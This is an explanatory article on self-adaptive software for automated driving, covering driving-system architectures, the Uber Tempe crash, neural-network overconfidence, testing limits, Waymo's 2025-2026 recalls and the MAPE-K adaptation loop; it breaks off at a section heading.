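# Self-adaptive software for self-driving cars that meet situations outside their testing

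## Driving software and the limits of testing

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human. Its core today consists largely of neural networks, mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers that engineers tune on recorded examples until the outputs are right. This tuning, called training, and the testing after it cover a finite set of situations, but there is no limit to the situations a car can meet on public roads. When a car meets something unlike anything in that set, the software can fail badly and give no sign of it. Researchers in self-adaptive systems, a branch of software engineering that studies programs that change their own behaviour while running, propose adding a second layer of software that monitors the driving software during the drive, estimates whether it is still trustworthy, and intervenes if it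 is not. How much a car needs this layer depends on how driving software fails and how many failures engineers can find and remove beforehand.

### From sensors to steering

The classical design is a pipeline of separate modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes what each module usually does. Perception uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to detect and classify objects and estimate their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts their paths over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a safe and comfortable path for the car, and control converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. A detailed map often makes perception easier.

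Engineers like this arrangement because they can trace a fault to one module and replace it. Problems tend to arise where one module passes information to the next. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a perception module may score well on detection benchmarks that have little to do with planning. The planner may also have to work from a late or coarse summary of the sensor data. Kapse (2026) notes in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that an object detector typically passes on a box and a label and drops the rest of the scene, and that a misread traffic light leads to a wrong planned path.

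The alternative is to train one system "end to end", from sensor data to driving action. An early example was ALVINN, a 1989 network with 29 hidden units that turned a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a coarse range image into a steering direction. Many present systems, by contrast, keep object lists, maps and other intermediate structure. Guan and colleagues still call them end-to-end because engineers train all the parts together to improve the final plan. Most learn by imitating recorded expert driving. Waymo, the robotaxi company, combines the two designs. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that merges camera, lidar and radar data, a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text together) for unusual scenes, and a decoder that generates the car's path, with explicit representations of objects and road layout in between.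 According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla and Wayve describe their systems in much the same way. Joint training reduces some of the problems of making separate modules work together, but it also makes it harder to establish why the car did what it did.

### An error passing through the modules

Every driving system has operating limits, which are the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is designed for. Engineers call these limits its "operational design domain". In 2018 Uber was testing cars in Tempe, Arizona, on routes it had mapped in advance, at up to 45 mph, off the highways, in any light, and in most weather short of heavy rain or snow. On the evening of 18 March, one of these cars was within all of its limits when it struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road. The US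 National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data, and readers can follow the error from one module to the next in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, at a distance of about 350 feet, but the software failed to classify her correctly. It labelled her a vehicle, then "other", then a vehicle again, and alternated between the two labels for about a second. It switched to a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, to "other" at 1.5 seconds and back to a bicycle at 1.2 seconds. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

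The prediction module predicted an object's movement from its label and past positions. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the past positions. It therefore treated a newly relabelled object as stationary, and one that kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a moment as travelling along the next lane. Neither forecast crossed the car's path, so the planner did not route the car around the object. At 1.5 seconds the object was partly in the car's lane, and the planner drew a path around it. At 1.2 seconds the label changed again, the object was directly ahead, and there was no longer room to steer around it.

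Uber's engineers feared false alarms, so they had the system wait one second after detecting an emergency before responding. If the braking it was allowed could no longer prevent a collision by then, the system would sound an alert and slow gently instead of braking hard to reduce the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The car was 74 metres from the point of collision 3.9 seconds before impact. At about 45 mph, it needed roughly 42 metres to stop within Uber's own limits on how hard it could brake and how quickly deceleration could increase. Volvo, which built the car, simulated what its factory-fitted emergency braking would have done if Uber's system had not switched it off. In the simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and hit her at under 10 mph in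 the other three.

The NTSB identified the human operator, who was looking at a phone, as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber corrected the known fault in the software and said the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). The fault lay partly in handwritten rules, so machine learning was not solely to blame. The case illustrates brittleness well, because a modest departure from what the designers had provided for, a pedestrian where they expected none, produced a nearly complete failure instead of slightly worse driving. The system never reported a fault, and although its label for one object changed repeatedly within four seconds, no part of the software slowed the car in response.

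### Unfamiliar inputs and confident answers

An unfamiliar, or "out-of-distribution", input is sensor data that differ markedly from the data engineers used to train and test the software. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, imagines training data in two clusters, one from dry roads and one from wet. Data from a damp road fall between the clusters, and the software may arbitrarily treat the road as either dry or wet. Data from a frozen road lie far outside both clusters, and the training data give no basis for any response.

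An input can also be unfamiliar even when everything in it is ordinary. If a person with a hand on a stop sign is a pedestrian leaning on a fixed post, the car should stop and then proceed. If the person is a construction worker holding a loose pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign. Operating limits give little protection in cases like this because both scenes can occur on the same street in the same weather.

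One would like the software's confidence to drop on such inputs. The term for what should rise is model uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from what a learned model has not seen and that more data could reduce. It differs from the uncertainty about, say, whether a person standing at the kerb will step out, which remains however much data one collects. A standard classifier does not report model uncertainty at all, for reasons that lie in its arithmetic. The network computes a score *f*ₖ for each class *k* it has been built to recognise and converts the scores into shares:

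*p*ₖ = exp(*f*ₖ) / Σᵣ exp(*f*ᵣ)

The shares always add up to one, and there is no share for "none of these". They depend only on the gaps between scores, which can be large even for an input that resembles nothing in the training data.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type of network is almost inevitably overconfident on some inputs unlike those it was trained on. A ReLU network is built from units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. If an input *x* is multiplied by a growing number α, α*x* eventually stays in one region, where the score for class *k* is α(*v*ₖ·*x*) + *a*ₖ. The gap between the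 highest score and the others then grows in proportion to α, and the network's confidence in its top class approaches 100%. With two classes and a gap of 2α, confidence is 88% at α = 1 and 99.995% at α = 5, even though the input has moved further from the training data. Rescaling the confidences afterwards, a common correction, does not detect these inputs.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not carry over directly to images, because pixel values are bounded and a camera image cannot move arbitrarily far from the training data. For images, the evidence of overconfidence is experimental, but there is plenty of it. They also found that training a network to be unsure about noise images lowered its confidence on some unrelated real images, with little loss of accuracy, so training can reduce overconfidence. Methods for measuring a model's uncertainty on the road try to improve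 on this.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Confidence matters more because networks often learn something that merely accompanied the right answer in the training data, rather than the right rules. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many of the known failures of deep learning are symptoms of this one problem.

The standard driving example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). A network learns to drive from video that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the human brakes. The rule "brake when the light is on" fits the recordings almost perfectly but is useless on the road, because the light comes on only after the car has begun to brake. Without the dashboard in the video, the network has to learn from what made the driver brake, such as a pedestrian.

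They point to earlier results in a realistic driving game, where something similar seems to have happened. A network that received the car's recent path as an extra input matched held-out recordings better than one without it. But when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance and had about twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38 on average, with a wide spread), so a test against recordings would have picked the worse driver. Small errors also compound once an imitating system is in control, because each deviation from what the expert would have done leads to situations that are rarer in the training data, where another error is more likely.

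Current planners still show the pattern, though less crudely. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) deleted the objects a trained end-to-end planner had perceived, one at a time, and measured how far the planned path moved. On average, objects that could physically affect the car had 9.5 times the influence of objects that could not. In individual frames, however, the most influential irrelevant object shifted the plan as much as a real cause did. Suppressing the irrelevant objects changed the usual error scores by less than 0.1 metres, so those scores would not have revealed the problem.

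*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) provides the cleanest measurement of how much unfamiliar situations impair driving software. It uses 100 pairs of short simulated routes. The routes in each pair have the same road and traffic, but one includes a change absent from the standard scenarios, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. Across seven learned driving systems, the success rate was on average 22.8% lower on the changed routes than on the familiar ones. The four best systems then faced a wall across the road, usually printed with a life-size picture of a road. Their scores fell from near perfect to zero, even though one of them had lidar, which detects a wall whatever is printed on it.

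Better perception would not have prevented this. One of the seven systems, PlanT 2.0, received the true positions of all objects directly from the simulator, and its success rate still fell by 31.8%. The success rate of a handwritten planner with the same kind of access fell by 1.8%, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers had extended that planner to cover the new scenarios. They do not claim that their figures transfer to real roads, and systems trained on far more varied data may well do better.

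Making the network reason in words before it acts has not clearly helped. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) trained five vision-language models, with one to seven billion parameters, to explain what would have prevented an accident before choosing an action. The models mostly became more cautious. But hiding the object that caused the accident changed their decisions about as often as hiding an irrelevant one, whereas people changed theirs only when the cause was hidden.

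### How many miles would be enough

Even if engineers cannot work out a network's rules from its parameters, they can still drive the car and count its failures. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a car would have to drive to show that it is safe.

Suppose fatal failures occur independently at a constant rate *r* per mile. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which for small *r* is very nearly exp(−*rn*). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *r*, a failure-free run of that length must have had at most a 5% chance of happening at rate *r*:

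exp(−*rn*) ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ −ln(0.05) / *r* ≈ 3.0 / *r*

American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Putting *r* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ into the formula gives about 275 million miles that must be driven without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need twelve and a half years to drive that far. One death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. A car exactly as safe as the average human driver would pass the test only one time in twenty. Other questions, such as how much safer a car is than human drivers, require even more miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot supply the evidence before release.

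Fleets have grown a great deal since then, and the total is no longer absurd. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, puts Waymo's distance without a human driver at over 170 million miles by the end of 2025. It is harder to decide which miles count. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that each software update or change in the surroundings potentially invalidates earlier experience, and that the human rate varies with many factors. A researcher replying in the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* thread thought the RAND calculation unrealistic for another reason: it treats the car as a completely unknown black box, while developers have grounds for confidence before the first mile and gain more from safe driving. That seems to me an accurate description of how engineers reason, but they must then justify their initial confidence, and the researcher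 conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove.

Tempe shows how little repeated testing can achieve. Uber's fleet had driven the 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times, or over half a million miles, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, but the flaw remained.

### Why fixing failures one by one may stall

Developers also fix the failures they find while driving, then drive on to find more. Koopman has objected to relying on this process since *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). If the distribution of rare events has a heavy tail, there are so many kinds of rare event that together they remain common, even though each kind is unlikely ever to turn up in testing.

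In an invented example, there are 100 "occasional" kinds of surprise, each occurring once per million miles, and 100,000 "exotic" kinds, each occurring once per billion miles. Each group produces one surprise per 10,000 miles, so a car meets a surprise every 5,000 miles on average. A fleet then drives 10 million miles, and engineers permanently fix every kind of surprise it meets.

| Miles driven | Occasional kinds left | Exotic kinds left | Miles between surprises |
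|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 million | about 0 | about 99,000 | about 10,100 |
| 20 million | about 0 | about 98,000 | about 10,200 |

The rate of surprises halves over the first 10 million miles but falls by only 1% over the next 10 million. Removing half of the exotic kinds of surprise would take nearly 700 million miles. These figures assume that every repair works and that no new kinds appear.

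Koopman doubts both assumptions. Retraining sometimes fails to remove the behaviour it targets, and he speculates that this may be because end-to-end training makes the behaviour hard to isolate. He uses a lottery comparison to show how even a large dataset can mislead. A sample of a million Powerball tickets will probably contain no grand prize, so a model fitted to that sample would not account for the outcome that matters most.

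Koopman's argument depends on the shape of the tail, which no one has measured directly. If all surprises were of the occasional kind, driving and fixing would work very well. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) offers some indirect evidence. In its data from human drivers and several automated fleets, the extremes of risky driving fit one simple formula, a power law, under which extreme values thin out slowly. But the formula describes how extreme behaviour gets, while Koopman's argument is about how many different kinds of surprise exist.

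### The case for more data and better simulation

Many developers would say that the problem may never disappear but is shrinking fast enough. Waymo describes a cycle in which one model searches the driving record for poor behaviour, engineers generate better alternatives as new training data, and a simulator tests the result before it reaches the road. Simulation is meant to supply situations that occur too rarely on the road. Waymo (2026) reports driving billions of miles in virtual worlds and using a generative model to produce artificial camera and lidar data for events such as a vehicle coming the wrong way.

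Testing can also focus on situations where failures are likely. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* notes that random testing may consist almost entirely of safe, uninformative cases. It proposes finding the region where failures cluster, testing heavily there, and still estimating how often such failures would occur in normal operation. That estimate would be easier if the tail followed a known formula. This approach answers the RAND arithmetic, which assumes ordinary driving, but it deals less well with the heavy tail because a directed search can only concentrate on situations the simulator can produce. Koopman expects generated data to help but not to be enough.

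The strongest evidence on this side is the crash record. Tsui reports 82% to 92% fewer crashes that deploy an airbag, cause an injury or cause a serious injury than average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same cities. These are the company's own figures, but such crashes are far more frequent than deaths, so 170 million miles is a large sample for them. Given these figures, I find it hard to argue that training and testing have failed. But they are averages, and a fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall and still have no sensible response to a particular strange scene, as the recent robotaxi recalls suggest.

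Waymo writes that no amount of simulation can replicate the range of situations its cars meet when driving fully autonomously. A separate validation layer on board each car verifies every path the trained model generates.

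## Recent robotaxi failures and their corrections

Waymo's robotaxis provide an unusually full public record of driving software failing on the road, because companies must report safety defects they find in their vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Waymo filed at least five such reports between December 2025 and November 2026. These are called recalls, although no car has to go back to a garage. Waymo owns the fleet and either sends the cars new software or narrows the conditions in which they may drive.

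Waymo writes these filings itself and usually gives the cause of a failure in a sentence or two, which is enough to place most of the failures in one of three groups. The software may fail to recognise the hazard, recognise it but give priority to something else, or recognise it but respond too weakly, for instance by slowing down when the car should stop.

### School buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. Waymo's cars could do this, and they also had features to keep them from holding up "priority vehicles", which Waymo defined to include school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), these features did not interfere with stopping for school buses until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Waymo deployed the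 release widely in mid-September. After that, the software in a car stopping or waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its arm out.

The first known case came on 22 September, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the bus's stop arm had folded back. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such incidents found the cause, and on 30 October a company committee decided to issue a correction before the next regular release. Waymo updated all 3,067 cars in its fleet between 5 and 17 November. Since then, the software has no longer prioritized getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo attributed 12 police citations and no collisions to the fault.

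The scene was familiar, and the cars detected the buses and began to respond correctly, but the software then set the wrong priority. The error arose because engineers had changed one of two parts of the software that previously worked together. Koopman's objection that each software update may invalidate earlier driving experience fits this case very well.

It is less clear whether the correction worked. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 illegal passings of stopped school buses that autumn. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road (NPR, *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, 2025). Waymo received a 20th citation after saying it had fixed the problem (CBS News, *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*). Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, still said the November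 updates had made the cars better than human drivers at this (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). The NTSB then began investigating another passing, from January 2026 (Geo News, *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue*, 2026).

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query", a formal review of whether a remedy works. The agency found that most of the incidents occurred after the date of the remedy (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Waymo replied that its cars have received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

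These statements are compatible. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while nearly a year passed between the correction and the query, so most of the incidents could have happened after the correction even if they had become much rarer. But the cars kept passing school buses, probably because the behaviour had several causes and the correction removed one. Atlanta's school district reported six passings in a count that begins in May 2025, three months before the faulty release (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025)). In the incident that prompted the original investigation, which NHTSA described in a letter to Waymo, the car came out of a side street at a right angle to the bus and passed in front of it. That does not much resemble a car waiting for a bus and moving off too early. The lack of recent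 citations is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the first case on Waymo's own list did not lead to a citation.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected the water and flagged it as possibly too deep to cross. The car slowed but drove on, and the flood swept it away (Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a general defect in which a car on a faster road may slow but not stop when it detects water that might be too deep to cross.

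The software recognized the hazard and flagged that the car might not get through, but it failed to respond correctly. The filing gives no reason why the defect is confined to faster roads. Engineers may have set the software to avoid stopping in a fast lane, which is also dangerous.

Waymo narrowed the cars' operating limits the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. The restriction applied to all 3,791 cars and made them less likely to reach deep water, but it did not change how they behave once there. Waymo described it as an interim remedy and said it was still developing the final one. In its reply, NHTSA marked the remedy as not supplied and required an amended report.

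The interim remedy lasted about a month. In May, videos showed two Waymo cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm, and the company suspended its service in six cities across Texas, Georgia and Tennessee. It had believed it could correct the software without interrupting service, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. Keeping cars away from floods requires predicting where the floods will be, and a storm can fill a street faster than a company can redraw a map. Cars would still need to be able to stop at deep water, however good the forecasts.

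### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. In six incidents in Phoenix the following April, five of them on one day, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the cars did not recognise the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures and response to them.

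On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where construction was under way. According to the filing, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

A passenger's account from that month may illustrate the second cause. Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding from San Mateo to San Francisco when, he told CBS, the robotaxi sped up despite construction signs, lights and police ahead. He said lanes were merging and there were cars "all over the place" (CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The software may have prioritised the merging traffic over the closure, or it may not have recognised the closure, but a passenger could not tell which.

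Waymo stopped freeway driving again and began sending out new software on 16 June, and all its cars had it by 29 June. The software recognises construction zones better and gives them more weight relative to other hazards. It also slows a car when it detects that the car may be in one, whereas the earlier response depended on certainty. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned construction zones, and it expanded remote assistance for cars that enter one anyway. Remote assistants answer queries sent by the car or suggest a course, usually without steering it.

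Sources differ on when the cars returned to the freeways. Waymo told NHTSA in a filing that it "began to resume" freeway operations on 25 June. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on 29 July. A day later, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) still put the Bay Area return "in the coming days". The filing is the better source for when the return began. Waymo may have reopened freeways gradually, with the Bay Area among the last places, which would explain the later reports, but none of the three sources confirms this.

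### The failures of November 2026

The June software did not solve the problem either. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents involving Waymo's cars on freeways between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November three cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles conducting a traffic break, a rolling roadblock that holds back traffic behind it. The car drove briefly on the shoulder before police blocked its way. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* gives the dates of both incidents.

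Waymo narrowed its operating limits on 6 November so that its cars would encounter fewer closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into freeway lanes that crews had closed with cones (Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a Reuters report on Waymo's filing).

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department stressed that the latest incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections made after the incidents in May. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations.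 Waymo then took its driverless cars off freeways in the rest of the country, though it said it would continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The recall for closed freeway lanes, number 26E086, has no software remedy yet, so the cars stay off freeways. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the filings in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, attributes the autumn incidents to the cars' failure to correctly identify lanes closed by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles. This second-hand account leaves open whether priorities also played a part, as they may have in May.

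The other recall, 26E087, followed a collision on 8 May at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The software had recognised the command but stopped applying it once the officer was out of view. Waymo sent out a correction between mid-September and 6 November, and it knows of no other collision with this cause.

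This failure fits the three categories less neatly than the others do. It is probably closest to a response that was too weak, because the response did not last. The software also discarded information that was still valid, as Uber's software did in the Tempe crash, where it discarded an object's past positions whenever the object's label changed.

### The failures in proportion

Waymo now claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, up from the 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries it claimed in December 2025. Analyses by Ars Technica and Understanding AI, which NPR describes as independent, supported the earlier claim that the cars are safer. Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the crash rate per million miles is falling (Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*).

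The main criticism of the comparison is that its human benchmark may not match the conditions in which Waymo's cars drive. Human crash rates vary with the road, the hour, the weather, the age of the car and the state of the driver, and Waymo chooses where and when its cars drive. It can withdraw them from flooded districts and freeways while people in the same city keep driving. A fair benchmark has to describe people driving on the same mix of roads in the same conditions, and Waymo, which has the most to gain from the result, constructs the benchmark itself. Waymo says its benchmarks are statistically comparable (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). Even a generous correction would probably leave the cars ahead. A 95% advantage would disappear only if properly matched human drivers had one-twentieth as many serious crashes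 as in the benchmark.

Crash rates also omit faults that cause no collisions, and better matching would not change this. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault it recalled in 2025 or from the 11 closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026. School bus laws exist because a child may run out from in front of the bus, but a car that passes illegally will usually hit no one. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the street near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Federal investigators are examining that crash separately.

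The failures also come in clusters. Five of the Phoenix incidents happened on one day, seven cars entered the Bay Area construction lanes on another, and in November there were two groups of three. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place, but Kalra and Paddock assumed in their mileage calculation that failures occur independently. If failures cluster, a given number of miles without a serious crash is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because the fleet may not yet have encountered a place or time where several of its cars would fail together.

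### Which failures an alarm would have caught

An alarm for unfamiliar inputs, a natural first idea for a second layer of software, would have helped with only some of these failures.

| Failure | Where it arose | Would an alarm for unfamiliar inputs help? |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Wrong priority | No: the scene was ordinary |
| Ramp closures in Phoenix, April 2026 | Not recognised | Possibly |
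| Flooded road in San Antonio, April 2026 | Response too weak | Little: the software had already detected the water |
| Officer's hand signal, May 2026 | Response too weak (it did not last) | No: the intersection looked clear |
| Coned-off lanes in the Bay Area, May 2026 | Not recognised, wrong priority, or both | In part |
| Closed lanes and traffic break, autumn 2026 | Probably not recognised | Possibly |

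The entries marked "possibly" deserve some caution. Cones and closure signs are common on American roads, and a network can miss a familiar object in a familiar setting, which leaves nothing strange for the alarm to detect. The traffic break is a better candidate, since few drives include a line of patrol cars holding back freeway traffic. Another comes from a May 2026 video in which a Waymo car appeared to run a red light in Dallas. Waymo said that the light "was heavily dimmed" (Dallas Observer).

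For the school buses, checking the car's intended action would have been more useful than checking its inputs. Such a check could apply a simple rule that the car must not move off while the bus has its stop arm out. Waymo's on-board validation layer did not stop the cars from passing the buses, possibly because it checked only for collisions. According to the recall filing, the systems for detecting and avoiding collisions remained fully functional as the cars drove past, but a path around a stopped bus can be free of collisions and still be illegal.

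In San Antonio, the software had no rule to stop the car when its assessment of the water was uncertain. Such rules are hard to set because a fleet that stops at every uncertainty causes other problems, as happened in San Francisco when Waymo cars shut down during the December 2025 power outage.

### Engineers did the adapting

People at Waymo, not the cars themselves, noticed the failures, worked out the causes, chose a change and installed it. They did this through engineering teams and committee meetings, but the steps are the same four (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) that make up the MAPE-K loop, the standard design for self-adaptive software.

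These corrections took weeks or months, much longer than a car in traffic has to react. Eight weeks passed between the first known school bus case and the end of the software rollout. NHTSA estimated at the time that the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, so the cars covered about 16 million miles in that period, though not all of them had the fault throughout. The construction-zone software reached every car six weeks after the Bay Area incidents, and the correction for hand signals took six months from the collision.

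Waymo could narrow the operating limits much faster, within a day of the San Antonio flood. But this is a crude measure, and it failed both times the company applied it selectively. Cars were in floodwater again a month later, and in closed freeway lanes again after three days. Taking the cars off freeways altogether keeps them out of closed freeway lanes, but it also ends the freeway service.

This delay is the best practical argument for moving some of the adapting into the car. A change made during the drive could help the first or second car that reaches a closed lane, while a fleet-wide correction takes several weeks. The argument against it is that Waymo's engineers had weeks to find causes and validated the school bus correction before releasing it, yet the problem still came back. Software that changes a car's behaviour within seconds would have to get the change right with far less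 information and no time for a trial.

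## How self-adaptive software is structured

The idea of software that does this work itself comes from data centres. In 2001 IBM warned that computing systems, some with tens of millions of lines of code, were becoming almost impossible for people to manage. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), two IBM researchers, Kephart and Chess, proposed that an administrator give a system high-level goals, and that the system configure, optimise, repair and protect itself to meet them. The name comes from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heartbeat and other functions without conscious effort. A diagram in IBM Research's *Autonomic Computing Research Challenges* (2005) shows the arrangement that researchers now apply to cars. A manager sits above a managed element, such as a server, and repeats the four steps of the MAPE-K loop, where K stands for the knowledge the steps share.

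The design has carried over from servers to cars almost unchanged, even though an administrator can usually undo a bad change to a server. Much of the research on vehicles concerns how to implement each step.

### From servers to a general design

The loop does not specify what the manager has to know about the system below it. Rainbow, a framework that David Garlan and colleagues published in 2004, gave the manager an architectural model of the running system, which described its components, the connections between them and the constraints they should satisfy. If a web service responds too slowly, the manager can use the model to find which servers carry the load, and then add another server.

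In 2007 Jeff Kramer and Jeff Magee divided self-adaptive software into three layers, adapting a design Erann Gat introduced for robots in the late 1990s. The bottom layer runs the components and reports their state. The middle layer responds to changes using stored plans. If none is suitable, the top layer works out a new one from the system's goals, which takes longer.

*State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) uses a two-principle definition by the software engineer Danny Weyns. The external principle is that the system achieves its goals despite change and uncertainty, with little or no human intervention. The internal principle is that the system has two distinct parts. The managed system does the job, which here is driving. The managing system observes the managed system and its surroundings, and changes how the managed system does the job. A driving network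 that has learned to slow down in rain would count as self-adaptive by the external principle alone. To meet the internal principle as well, another part of the software must observe the network and be able to change it.

A human operator may still carry out some of the steps, or watch the system and act only when necessary.

### One pass through the loop

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) when it enters fog. The numbers that follow are invented, but the physics is standard.

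In the monitoring step, the managing system gathers data about the driving software and the road. It records how far away the perception software first detects objects, and this distance has fallen to 25 metres. (Runtime monitors, the programs that notice such changes, have problems of their own.)

The analysis step compares the new figure with a goal, which is that the car must be able to stop within the distance it can see. If the car takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², its stopping distance from speed *v* is

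*d* = 0.5*v* + *v*²/(2 × 6)

At 20 m/s this gives 10 + 33.3, or about 43 metres. The car would need 18 metres more than it can see, so the analysis step reports that the car no longer meets the goal.

The planning step looks for a change that restores the goal. The highest safe speed is the one at which stopping takes exactly 25 metres:

0.5*v* + *v*²/12 = 25, so *v*² + 6*v* − 300 = 0 and *v* = −3 + √309 ≈ 14.6 m/s

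The planner therefore caps the speed at about 14.6 m/s, or 33 mph. In the execution step, the managing system writes this cap into the driving software, which chooses paths as before.

The shared knowledge includes the reaction time, the braking rate and the goal itself, and an error in any of them affects every step that uses it. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², stopping from 14.6 m/s takes about 34 metres. If a stationary object appears 25 metres ahead, the car would hit it at roughly 8 m/s, even though every step worked as designed. The goal may also be too lenient. On a narrow road, an oncoming car at the same speed needs its own stopping distance within the same 25 metres, so the cap would have to fall to 9.6 m/s.

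The change also takes time. Slowing from 20 to 14.6 m/s at a gentle 2 m/s² takes 2.7 seconds and 47 metres, and the car is going too fast for the visibility throughout. Braking at 6 m/s² cuts the distance to 16 metres but makes it more likely that a following driver, also in fog, will hit the car from behind. Mahdavi Hezavehi finds that most methods for choosing an adaptation weigh only its expected benefit. Some also consider drawbacks such as the delay before a change takes effect, but researchers have largely ignored risk. That may be acceptable for a server, but in the fog example, choosing between gentle and hard braking depends almost entirely on comparing their risks.

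### What an adaptation can change

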